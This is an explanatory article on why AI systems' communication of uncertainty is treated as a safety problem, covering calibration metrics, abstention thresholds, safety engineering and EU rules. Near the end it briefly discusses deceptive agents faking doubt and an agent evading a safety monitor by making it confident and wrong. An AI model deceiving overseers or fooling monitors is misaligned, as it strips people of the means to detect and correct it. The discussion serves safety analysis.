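# Why accurate communication of AI uncertainty is treated as a core safety problem in high-stakes deployment

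## What it means for an AI system to communicate its uncertainty accurately

Many AI systems can estimate how likely a given output is to be wrong. Communicating uncertainty means passing that estimate on to whoever relies on the output, whether as a percentage, a cautious phrase, an alarm or a refusal to answer. The communication is accurate when signs of doubt appear on the outputs that are likely to be wrong, and when their strength matches the risk of error. AI safety researchers care about this most in high-stakes settings, where a single undetected error can cause severe or irreversible harm. A wrong output or action with no sign that it may be wrong is called an unflagged error, or silent failure, and nothing prompts the doctor, engineer or computer program that receives it to check.

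Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give a medical example. A program examines a scan of a patient's eye and estimates the chance that the retina is diseased. The estimate is 0.1% for one patient and 30% for another. Neither scan counts as "likely diseased", so if the program reports only a label, both patients get the same one. A doctor who sees the percentages would probably treat the two differently. If the percentages are accurate, about one in a thousand patients like the first has the disease, compared with about three hundred in a thousand like the second, for whom a further test looks well worth the trouble. But if the true share of disease among scans rated 30% is 3% or 60%, the doctor will misjudge the patient's risk.

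### Where uncertainty comes from

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) distinguishes uncertainty that comes from chance (aleatoric) from uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge (epistemic). The toss of a fair coin is uncertain in the first way, and studying the coin for longer does not help anyone predict it. Someone who knows no Swahili and has to guess whether "kichwa" means head or tail also has a fifty-fifty chance of being right, but can settle the question with a dictionary. A single percentage can obscure which kind of uncertainty is present. In the paper's example, a weather forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may offer 20% as a best guess from very little data.

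Whether uncertainty counts as chance or as lack of knowledge can depend on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) points out that a die roll counts as chance only for a model that ignores the die's exact motion; a richer model could in principle predict the roll. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) goes further and shows that the standard definitions contradict each other. Its example is a learner that has narrowed its hypotheses to two, one in which an event is certain and one in which it is impossible. Some researchers measure lack of knowledge by how much the remaining hypotheses disagree, which puts it at its maximum here, while others measure it by how many hypotheses remain, which puts it close to zero.

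Conversation also blurs the line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) recognise questions they cannot answer. In one example, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog on a prescription of 5 mg per kilogram, but does not mention the dog's weight. More medical training data would not supply that weight, but a system that can ask the owner for it removes the uncertainty in one turn.

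Either kind of uncertainty can lead to a wrong output, so the distinction matters little when deciding whether to warn. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022), the study behind the retinal example, uses total uncertainty for that reason. The distinction matters more when deciding what to do next, because a second opinion or a better scan can help with missing knowledge but can't reduce uncertainty that comes from chance.

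### Internal and expressed uncertainty

Internal uncertainty is the uncertainty researchers can measure in the model itself. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes several ways to measure it. One is to read the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. Another is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and measure the probability it assigns to "true" rather than "false". A third is to ask the same question many times and check how often the answers agree. Expressed uncertainty is what the system tells the reader, in words, numbers or highlighting.

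The two can come apart, and Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, set out a way to measure the gap. Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened and the model answers 1932. The researcher draws ten more answers to the same question, and four of them contradict 1932. Internal confidence in the answer is then

1 − 4/10 = 0.6.

The "decisiveness" of the wording is the probability that a reader would give to 1932 based on the language alone. In practice, another language model estimates this probability. "It opened in 1932" might score 0.95, which leaves a gap of 0.35 from the model's internal confidence of 0.6. "Probably 1932, but I'm not sure" might score close to 0.6, which leaves almost no gap. The faithfulness of a whole response is one minus the average gap across its claims. Faithful uncertainty is expressed uncertainty that matches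 the model's internal uncertainty about that particular answer.

A model can express its uncertainty faithfully and still be wrong. If it produces the same wrong year ten times out of ten, a confident tone accurately reflects its internal state. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can fix. Accurate communication therefore requires both that the model's internal uncertainty track the truth and that its expressed uncertainty track its internal uncertainty.

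In the same paper, Yona and colleagues reserve the word "hallucination" for plausible falsehoods that a language model states with confidence, though many researchers use it for any factual error by a model. The narrower sense is the useful one here. Under it, a wrong date with a suitable hedge is still an error but not a hallucination, because the reader has been warned.

### Calibration and discrimination

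*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) gives two criteria for judging a confidence signal: whether the system is correct when it is confident, and whether its confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures.

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. In a perfectly calibrated system, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. A system is overconfident if its stated confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if it is lower. Discrimination is how well the system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

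A system can be perfectly calibrated without showing which of its answers are most likely to be wrong. For example, two systems might each answer the same 100 questions and get 80 right. System A attaches 80% confidence to every answer. System B attaches 95% to 60 of its answers, of which 57 are right, and 57.5% to the other 40, of which 23 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated. A reader with time to check only 40 answers would find 17 of system B's 20 errors by checking the 40 it was less confident about. With system A, the reader would have to pick at random and would find about 8.

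Calibration describes a group of answers, which for system A is every answer it has ever produced, so it doesn't show how reliable a particular answer is. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point about medicine, where a patient wants to know how reliable a test is in her own case and has little use for its average reliability.

Researchers mostly use three measures to put numbers on all this.

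To calculate expected calibration error, evaluators group answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. The formula is Σ (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|, where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. A score of zero means that average confidence matches accuracy in every bin.

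The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and both calibration and discrimination affect them. If an answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected score is lowest when c equals p, so overstating or understating confidence makes the expected score worse.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

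A third system, C, helps show what each measure detects. It sorts its answers exactly as B does, but assigns 99% confidence where B assigns 95%, and 90% where B assigns 57.5%.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 80% on all 100 | 95% on 60, 57.5% on 40 | 99% on 60, 90% on 40 |
| Right answers | 80 | 57 and 23 | 57 and 23 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.154 |
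| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.126 | 0.169 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

System C is badly overconfident. A reader who takes its 90% at face value expects 4 errors among those 40 answers and gets 17. But its ranking is as good as B's, and anyone with a record of its past results could repair it by reading "90%" as "57.5%". No such repair exists for system A, because relabelling a constant only gives another constant. That is a reason to regard poor discrimination as the deeper fault, though a user who meets system C without its track record is in some danger all the same. (Some papers turn the scales round. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, subtract both calibration error and Brier score from one, so that higher is better.)

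The repair also assumes that the inputs a system receives in use resemble those that developers used to train and test it. A difference between the two is called distribution shift. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained in San Francisco and then driven in a Boston winter. Band and colleagues tested the retinal classifiers under distribution shift by training them on scans from one collection and evaluating them on scans from India, which came from different patients and equipment.

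A calibration figure describes how a system performs on a particular population of inputs. Haußmann and colleagues note that most methods of estimating uncertainty are calibrated only for data like the training data. Whether the reported uncertainty rises when the data changes depends on the method, and some designs prevent it from rising properly. Rudner and Toner describe a program for reading handwritten zip codes that must divide 100% of its probability among the ten digits, even when the input is a squashed bug.

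### What form the signal takes, and who receives it

An uncertainty signal is meant to help someone choose what to do with a system's output. For AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, Rabanser and colleagues describe the options as acting on the output, verifying it or deferring. The best form of signal depends a good deal on who or what makes that choice.

A system can report its uncertainty as a number, either to a person, such as the doctor with the retinal scan, or to another program. Kirchhof and colleagues think numbers suit programs best, since it is easier to set a threshold on a figure than to interpret a sentence. For people, they prefer that the system list the possibilities still open, explain why it cannot decide between them, and state what would settle the question. A hedge such as "probably" or "I'm not certain" is simpler, but readers may not attach the intended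 probability to it. In a long answer, highlighting can show the reader which date or line of code is in doubt. An alarm suits someone who must react immediately, such as the driver of a partly automated car.

The remaining forms withhold the answer. Abstention is declining to answer or act because of uncertainty, and the user who asked receives the refusal. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) treats abstention as a spectrum that includes partial answers, and it counts refusals made because of possible harm. Kirichenko and colleagues exclude refusals made for reasons of policy, safety or copyright. Their narrower definition fits better here, because a chatbot that refuses to explain how to build a weapon may know the answer, so its refusal gives no information about its uncertainty.

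An AI system can ask the user for help, as with the question about the dog's weight, or it can ask a specialist. Deferral means handing a case to a person or another system because of uncertainty. After deferral, unlike after plain abstention, someone else makes the decision, and *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) explains that research on deferral usually models how well that person or system performs. In the retinal study, for example, a diagnosis goes through without review if the uncertainty estimate for the scan is below a threshold, and otherwise the scan goes to a medical expert.

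The goal for users is appropriate reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for themselves, makes this harder.

### Accuracy, blanket hedging and disclaimers

Communicating uncertainty accurately is different from being accurate. A system that is right 99 times in 100 but never signals doubt leaves its user to check every answer or none, while a system that is wrong one time in five can still communicate its uncertainty well. An average success rate doesn't capture this difference because, as Rabanser and colleagues observe, it can be the same for an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks and one that fails at random. Accuracy still matters, since a system that flagged all its errors but erred half the time would be honest but not very useful.

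More hedging doesn't make communication more accurate either. A chatbot that opens every reply with "I may be mistaken, but" does in words what system A does. Even if the hedge matched the chatbot's overall error rate, Yona and colleagues argue, it would still be uninformative about any single answer.

A standing disclaimer, such as a fixed line under the chat window warning that the system can make mistakes, has the same defect. It is true and may have some value as a general caution to new users, but it appears under right and wrong answers alike, and any signal that is identical on every output has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Wen and colleagues list a cautious answer with a disclaimer as one form of abstention, a response to risk in a particular query. Readers can learn something from a disclaimer used this way because it appears only on some answers.

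## The argument that silence about uncertainty is a safety problem

Most software faults are nuisances, and a chatbot that sounds too sure of itself can look like one more of them. The argument that its silence is a safety problem in high-stakes settings has five premises:

1. Deployed systems make errors, often on inputs that nobody foresaw.
2. The people and programs that rely on those systems often cannot detect the errors unaided.
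3. Developers can build systems that produce a signal which tracks error and that report it honestly.
4. The signal changes what people and programs do with the output.
5. The harm from unflagged errors grows as deployment spreads.

If all five hold, a system that doesn't indicate when it is likely to be wrong allows harm that its developers could have prevented, and that harm grows as more people rely on such systems. Accurate communication of uncertainty would then be one of the central problems of AI safety.

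### What each premise contributes

A system has to flag its uncertainty while it is running because engineers can't foresee every input it will get wrong. If they could, they could repair the system or keep those inputs away from it.

Silence about uncertainty is a safety problem only if the errors are also hard to see. When a compiler rejects a line of AI-written code, the programmer learns of the mistake within seconds and doesn't need a confidence score to find it. But a wrong drug dose in a fluent paragraph looks much like a right one. If doctors reliably caught such doses themselves, a warning would save them some time, but leaving it out wouldn't endanger anyone.

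Hidden errors are enough to make a system dangerous, but better communication can fix this only if the model's internal uncertainty tracks its mistakes and the model reports that uncertainty honestly. If the uncertainty is unrelated to the mistakes, reporting it won't help, and a hospital has to make the system safe in another way, perhaps by restricting what it does or having someone check every output. If the uncertainty does track the mistakes but the model states more confidence than it has, the fault lies in how developers train it to express itself.

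Experiments on automation bias are important to the argument because even an accurate warning prevents nothing if everybody dismisses it. The growth of deployment mostly adds urgency. Without that growth, silence about uncertainty would still be a safety problem in today's operating theatres, but the case for ranking it among the field's central problems would be weaker.

A little arithmetic shows how the premises combine. Suppose a system handles N cases and gets a fraction e of them wrong. Users notice a fraction d of the errors on their own. The system flags a fraction s of the errors they would have missed, and users respond correctly to a fraction a of those flags. If each error that slips through costs h, the signal prevents harm worth

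N · e · (1 − d) · s · a · h.

If a system makes errors on 5% of 10,000 scans and doctors catch 40% of those errors unaided, 300 errors remain. If the system flags 60% of these and doctors respond correctly to half of the flags, the signal stops 90 errors and 210 still reach patients. If doctors respond correctly to only one flag in ten, it stops 18. Because the formula multiplies its factors, the result is zero if any factor is zero, so strong evidence for four of the premises can't make up for a failure of the fifth.

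The formula leaves out the harm done by false alarms. It also slightly overstates how much the signal helps, because it treats the factors as independent. The odd-looking scans that mislead the doctor may well be the ones on which the system's uncertainty estimates are worst.

### Roots in safety engineering

The reasoning is older than modern AI. In *Safe Design*, the philosopher Hansson (2006) argues that a low probability of harm is not enough to make a design safe. He draws on decision theory, which uses "risk" for cases where the probabilities are known, as in roulette, and "uncertainty" for cases where they are not. An engineer who works with a new material faces uncertainty, because nobody knows the probabilities and the material may fail in ways nobody has thought of. Uncertainty in this sense is close to what machine learning researchers call epistemic uncertainty.

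Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. According to the risk analysis, the ship is extremely unlikely to sink and lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved, so it should sail without them. Hansson thinks a good engineer should insist on lifeboats anyway, because the calculations may be wrong and an error may be disastrous. The Titanic, which people believed to be unsinkable, carried lifeboats for about half of those on board.

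A confidence score is also a calculation that may be wrong. When a model gives an answer with 99% confidence, the 99% rests on the same training and assumptions as the answer. Hansson observes that it is difficult to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility of its own error. His reasoning supports the demand that AI systems disclose doubt, but it also counts against relying on the disclosure alone. Swedish engineers plan to bury nuclear waste deep in rock, in copper canisters surrounded by clay, so that if one barrier fails the others still hold. A model's report on its own reliability is a weaker barrier, because the flaw that makes the answer wrong may also make the report wrong.

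*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collected 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and sorted them into four groups. Inherently safe design removes a hazard, and safety reserves make a structure stronger than it should need to be. Safe fail means a system stays safe when it fails at its task, as an electrical fuse does. Procedural safeguards include training, audits and posted warnings. An AI system that stops or hands over when it is unsure is an example of safe fail, while one that only prints a caution is closer to a posted warning, which works only if somebody reads it.

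Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, brought this view of safety into machine learning with *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016). *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) gives the fullest version, defining safety as minimising both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of unwanted outcomes severe enough to count as harmful.

Ordinary training deals with only part of that. Developers look for a model h that makes the average loss on m training examples as small as possible:

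(1/m) Σ L(h(x_i), y_i),

where L measures how far the prediction h(x_i) is from the correct answer y_i. A low average is a good thing, but Varshney and Alemzadeh describe three kinds of uncertainty that it hides. There may be a distribution shift between training and use, and nobody may be able to find out how large it is. Even without one, rare kinds of case may be missing from the training examples, so that the model's output there depends on assumptions its designers built in. And any real deployment involves a finite number of cases. A clinic that runs a few dozen scans could suffer far more errors than the long-run average suggests, even with the best possible model.

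One remedy they discuss is the reject option, in which the model abstains and usually defers to a person. They caution that the model's confidence can be misleading where training data is missing. Classifiers are usually least confident near the boundary between two classes, which makes sense where there is plenty of data. But in a region with no training examples, the boundary's position is close to arbitrary, so the model can be confident about an input far from it without good reason. They therefore recommend always sending cases with rare combinations of features to a person. They also note that manual review suits only decisions that can wait. A system that acts within milliseconds needs something more like the dead man's switch on a train.

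The argument has a serious caveat. In 2016, its proponents already doubted that ordinary confidence scores would drop on the unforeseen inputs where people most need a warning.

### How AI researchers took up the argument

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, moved the emphasis from errors in general to errors made with confidence. It starts from distribution shift. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings will do very badly on noisy ones, yet it often reports high confidence in its mistakes, as some of the authors had seen. The paper's other examples are hypothetical. In one, a classifier gives a wrong diagnosis so confidently that no person reviews it. In another, an autonomous agent overloads a power grid because it is wrongly confident that a region is short of electricity.

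The paper uses these cases to derive two goals for a model on unfamiliar data. The model should often perform well, and it should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask for human input. The second goal may be achievable even when the first is not, because a model that cannot find the right answer only has to produce a high estimate of its own error rate. This gives some support to the claim that a usable signal can exist. The paper offers weaker evidence that confident errors cause harm, since it relies on one anecdote and several thought experiments.

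The first fatal crash of an assisted driving system soon strengthened this argument. According to *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017), a perception component mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky, and the error passed to the component that planned the car's motion. A motion planner like this is a clear example of a user that cannot detect an error unaided, because its only information about the road comes from perception.

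McAllister and colleagues propose that every component pass on the uncertainty of its outputs and take into account the uncertainty of the component before it. In their example, a car approaches an intersection where an oncoming vehicle is about to turn across its path, and the perception component gives a 20% chance that the other vehicle is signalling. If that component can output only a label, it outputs "not signalling", and the planner drives on as though the chance were zero. If it passes on the probability, the planner can work out how likely a collision is and slow down.

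The crash doesn't prove that passing on a probability would have prevented it. If the perception component gave "sky" as high a probability as it would have on any clear day, passing that on would have made no difference. The intersection example is also hypothetical, and it was designed so that there is useful uncertainty to pass on.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides safety research into robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (identifying them), alignment (steering systems) and systemic safety (reducing hazards around a deployed system), and places calibration under monitoring. People who oversee a system need to know when to trust it and when to override it. Otherwise, they may defer to it too readily and give up too much control.

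Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a system's honesty matters as well as its calibration. Language models at the time made up fluent explanations and gave different ones when asked again. If a model asserts only what its internal state supports, they argue, an overseer gets a more accurate picture of what it can and cannot do.

### Current statements

Rudner and Toner aim for a system that is useful in situations it handles well and harmless in the rest, though they don't expect anyone to achieve this completely. Developers cannot expose a system to every situation in which it might do badly, so they cannot verify in advance that its uncertainty will rise in a new one. Rudner and Toner therefore describe uncertainty estimates as an additional layer of safety and warn against letting them create false confidence, since a system may display high confidence in a situation unlike any its developers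 tested.

The main tension in the argument is that unforeseen inputs make warnings necessary, but nobody can promise that a warning will appear when such inputs occur. This doesn't defeat the argument, because a signal that catches many errors still prevents harm even if it misses the strangest ones. But good calibration in the laboratory supports the argument less than it may seem to.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) takes an engineering perspective and mostly concerns physical systems such as vehicles. Engineers normally certify a component for a defined set of operating conditions. The report notes that a machine learning system may be unable to recognise when it has left those conditions, and concludes that this makes it nearly impossible to develop meaningful safety metrics for the model itself. On this account, a system's silence about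 its uncertainty harms certifiers as well as users, because a measured failure rate is of little use if nobody can tell when it applies.

The report also describes how present methods fall short of what such systems need. A self-driving car has to forecast the paths of all the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around it, and a medical system may have to predict the location, surface shape and volume of a tumour. A single percentage cannot express the uncertainty in these predictions. According to the National Academies, researchers still lack general methods for representing such uncertainty and for calibrating it. Calibration is easier when outcomes are known quickly. A car can observe within seconds where other road users went and correct its estimates as it drives, whereas a hospital may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right.

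Yona and colleagues argue that as language models' outputs become more sophisticated, users find them harder to check independently, so honest communication of uncertainty becomes "a safety requirement". They compare the model to a doctor, whom patients trust because she distinguishes a diagnosis she is sure of from a hypothesis she is still testing. They also describe such communication as a form of honesty that makes human oversight possible, since a model's expression of doubt gives users a reason to verify the answer or look for another source.

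The claim about verification is plausible, but Yona and colleagues do not fully demonstrate it. Their evidence comes from short factual questions with clear answers, which are among the easiest to look up. Checking also does not always get harder as the work gets more advanced. A computer can check a very long formal proof, and a good set of tests will catch many faults in a large program. The claim looks strongest for work that has no such check, such as a legal opinion or a treatment plan, where users may have turned to the system because they could not judge the matter themselves.

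To the worry that attention to uncertainty will draw effort away from making models more knowledgeable, they reply that companies already have strong incentives to improve their models' knowledge, and that expressing uncertainty honestly deals with the errors that remain. If they are right, those incentives are a reason to give the neglected problem of uncertainty more attention, but they don't establish how it compares with other safety problems.

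### Whether the problem is core

The rival view is that communicating uncertainty is a matter of product quality rather than safety. On that view, the catastrophes that AI safety research exists to prevent would come from systems with the wrong goals, systems that deceive their overseers, or people who misuse capable systems. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes the field as focused on the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes robustness under changed conditions from having an appropriate objective, and finds no general rule that a larger distribution shift means a higher risk of catastrophe.

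There is a lot to be said for this. Good calibration is neutral about goals. An agent that pursues a harmful aim will pursue it more effectively if it can judge its own chances accurately, and a chatbot that marks the doubtful steps in a set of instructions is as helpful to an attacker as to anyone else. A system that sets out to deceive its overseers can fake its expressions of doubt along with everything else. (Some researchers propose building systems that are uncertain about their own goals, which bears more directly on misalignment, but that is a different thing from reporting doubt about an answer.)

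AI safety writing in 2026 seldom mentions uncertainty estimates but gives a great deal of space to deception, dangerous capabilities and misuse, which can suggest that those problems matter more. That impression depends partly on labels, since some related work appears under other names. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of research on AI safety, identifies eight types of risk. One is noise and outliers, where the representative work includes a method for detecting inputs that a model has misclassified or that lie outside its training data. Another is a lack of monitoring. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* includes robustness to distribution shift in its list of the field's main problems, which it takes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The number of papers on a problem is also weak evidence of its importance.

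Part of the disagreement is about the word "safety". Varshney and Alemzadeh count an unwanted outcome as a safety issue only if its human cost exceeds a threshold. They therefore treat errors in advertising placement, media recommendation and spam filtering as matters of service quality, and agree with the rival view about a large share of everyday AI products. Overconfidence that only lowers quality in those products becomes a safety problem in a system that helps decide on medical treatment. They add that societies set very different thresholds in different fields, tolerating hundreds of thousands of deaths a year on the roads but only tens in commercial aviation. Someone who reserves "safety" for threats to civilisation sets the threshold higher still, and would not count any number of misdiagnoses as a safety problem.

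One reply that holds even with that high threshold concerns oversight. Hendrycks and colleagues' point about knowing when to trust a system applies to any risk that worries its overseers, who often rely on AI tools to detect deception or misuse. Consider a monitor that reads records of an AI agent's work and labels each one "harmless" or "suspicious". Its developers trained it on records from earlier agents, so each new agent brings a distribution shift. Suppose it caught 95 of 100 planted deceptions in testing. It might catch 95 in 100 or only 20 from an agent that deceives in unfamiliar ways, and overseers couldn't tell which from the label "harmless" alone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had already observed that safety checks which rely on trained systems can fail silently when the data changes.

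If so, uncertainty also matters to the problems that proponents of the rival view put first. People can learn little from a deceptive agent's own statements of doubt, but an honest estimate of uncertainty from the monitor is very useful, because every claim that an agent is safe depends on how far people can trust the tools that examined it. This reply is limited, since knowing that a verdict is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one, and a capable agent might find inputs that make the monitor confident and wrong. The reply supports calling the problem core in the sense that other safety work depends on it, but it gives no reason to think that silence about uncertainty is the most likely cause of a catastrophe.

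### What official rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act turns parts of the argument into legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as safety components in transport, AI in robot-assisted surgery, software that sorts job applications, and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to tell the organisations using it, in the instructions for use, how accurate it is, by which metrics, and which known circumstances may affect that accuracy. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and requires the provider to declare the accuracy figures in the same instructions.

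Under *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its "capacities and limitations", detect anomalies and unexpected performance, and remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of the article's explicit mention of that bias. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, overseers should also be able to interpret outputs, disregard or override them, and interrupt the system where necessary.

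These provisions largely overlap with the five premises in assuming that systems err, that users may not notice, and that information about limitations will change what users do. But most of the information they require describes the system as a whole. An accuracy figure in a manual is more useful than a fixed disclaimer, but neither can show which of today's outputs to doubt. None of the three articles expressly requires a system to flag individual outputs as uncertain. Article 14 comes closest, because an overseer probably could not decide when to override a system without some indication of when it is likely to be wrong.

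The duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law dated 8 July 2026, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the part of the Act that contains these articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that the EU already regulates.

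Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. The bodies writing the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, reports that by October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

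In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. The draft recommended that manufacturers tell users about a device's performance and limitations. Such guidance describes what the agency expects but does not bind manufacturers as a law would.

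## What a warning is worth at low, high and extreme stakes

The formula N · e · (1 − d) · s · a · h gives the value of an uncertainty signal compared with doing nothing. That value grows in proportion to h, the harm from each uncaught error, so it has no upper limit as the stakes rise. But an organisation can also check every output or decide not to use the system, and at very high stakes either option may be better than a signal that misses some errors.

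### What makes a setting high-stakes

A setting is high-stakes if a single undetected error can cause harm that is either severe or irreversible. A power cut across a city is severe even if engineers restore the supply the next day. An AI agent that deletes the only copy of a family's photographs hurts nobody physically, but the loss cannot be undone once the error is discovered. Settings where harm builds up only over many mistakes do not count, such as a music service that keeps recommending songs people dislike.

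Stakes depend on what people use a system for, and the same chatbot might make errors at both low and high stakes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less damage than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator.

In the post *Low-stakes alignment*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care instead about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. After a distribution shift, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining on the new cases corrects it, and the total harm stays small.

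Christiano also defines low stakes more formally, using ρ for the most that any one decision can matter and k for the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results. The setting is low-stakes if ρk, the most damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. For example, if a shop's worst recommendation loses it $5 and it retrains the system after every 10,000 recommendations, it can lose at most $50,000 between retrainings, which a large retailer can absorb. A system that sets drug doses can kill a patient with a single decision, and retraining can't undo that.

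Retraining corrects an error only if somebody recognises it. A mistake that nobody notices may enter the new training data as a success, and the damage can then continue long after the first k decisions. Christiano also warns that a situation can be very risky even if every decision in it is low-stakes, because it can deteriorate in "a thousand tiny pieces" that people don't understand.

### How sure a system should be before it answers

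Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the system's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p · 1 − (1 − p) · L.

Answering is at least as good as abstaining when this is zero or more, which means when

p ≥ L/(1 + L).

If a wrong answer loses L times what a right answer earns, the confidence threshold for answering is 50% for L = 1, 75% for L = 3, 90% for L = 9 and 99% for L = 99. At L = 99, one wrong answer cancels 99 right ones. Kalai and colleagues put such penalties into test questions for language models, as does *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Language models often answer when they should abstain under this rule.

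The rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow, an engineer, studied machines that read printed characters and could reject an unclear one, leaving it for a rescan or for a person to inspect. Chow derived the best rejection rule in 1957 and analysed it further in a 1970 paper, which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. The machine should reject a character if the probability of its best guess is below 1 − t, where

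t = (W_r − W_c)/(W_e − W_c)

and W_e, W_r and W_c are the costs of an error, a rejection and a correct reading. In the scoring above, these costs are L, 0 and −1. That makes t equal to 1/(1 + L), so the threshold 1 − t is L/(1 + L) again.

Chow also showed that t is the rate at which errors fall as rejections rise. Rejecting another 100 borderline characters removes about 50 errors at L = 1, but only about one at L = 99, where the machine would have read the other 99 correctly. Chow observed that removing the last few errors generally takes excessive rejection.

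Meteorologists use similar reasoning in a model that dates to the 1920s. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson considers someone who can either pay for protection against bad weather or risk a larger loss. If the forecast probabilities are calibrated, this person should pay whenever the chance of bad weather exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss. Published estimates of that ratio are 0.125 for gritting winter roads and 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard growers. A 10% chance of frost is therefore enough reason for the grower to act, but not for the road authority.

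Using the rule requires two things that are often missing. One is a measure of how bad an error is and how bad abstaining is, in the same units. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, note that this is difficult when the two harms are measured in different units, as deaths and reviewers' hours are. An organisation can instead set a maximum error rate for the outputs it accepts, and accept as many as it can within that limit. Or it can set the share of outputs it must accept and minimise the error rate. Franc and colleagues prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of policy, which accepts an output if its expected loss is below some cut-off.

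The rule also requires a roughly accurate probability. System C from the earlier comparison states 90% confidence in answers that are right 57.5% of the time. With L = 3, it would answer all of them, because 90% exceeds the 75% threshold, and would lose an average of 0.7 points per answer. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, observed the same kind of mistake in an experiment where one AI model checked short briefs that another had drafted from company filings. When the reviewing model had the drafter's true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo gave it a rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. The reviewer was a single model working with explicit costs, so the result is weak evidence of how people would behave.

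### An example with 1,000 cases

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 of them wrong. Checking a case costs 2 and always catches any error. A missed error costs C. The system flags 150 cases, including 40 of the 50 it gets wrong.

Without any checking, the errors cost 50C. Checking everything costs 2,000. Checking only the flagged cases costs 300, plus 10C for the ten errors the system didn't flag.

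| Cost of a missed error (C) | Check nothing (50C) | Check everything | Check flagged cases (300 + 10C) | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 250 | 2,000 | 350 | Check nothing |
| 40 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 700 | Check flagged cases |
| 100 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 1,300 | Check flagged cases |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 2,000 | 10,300 | Check everything |
| 10,000 | 500,000 | 2,000 | 100,300 | Check everything |

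Checking just the flagged cases is the best policy only when C is between 7.5 and 170. About 27% of the flagged cases are wrong (40 of 150), so checking them, at a cost of 2 each, is worthwhile only when C exceeds 7.5. About 1.2% of the unflagged cases are wrong (10 of 850), so checking those too is worthwhile only when C exceeds 170.

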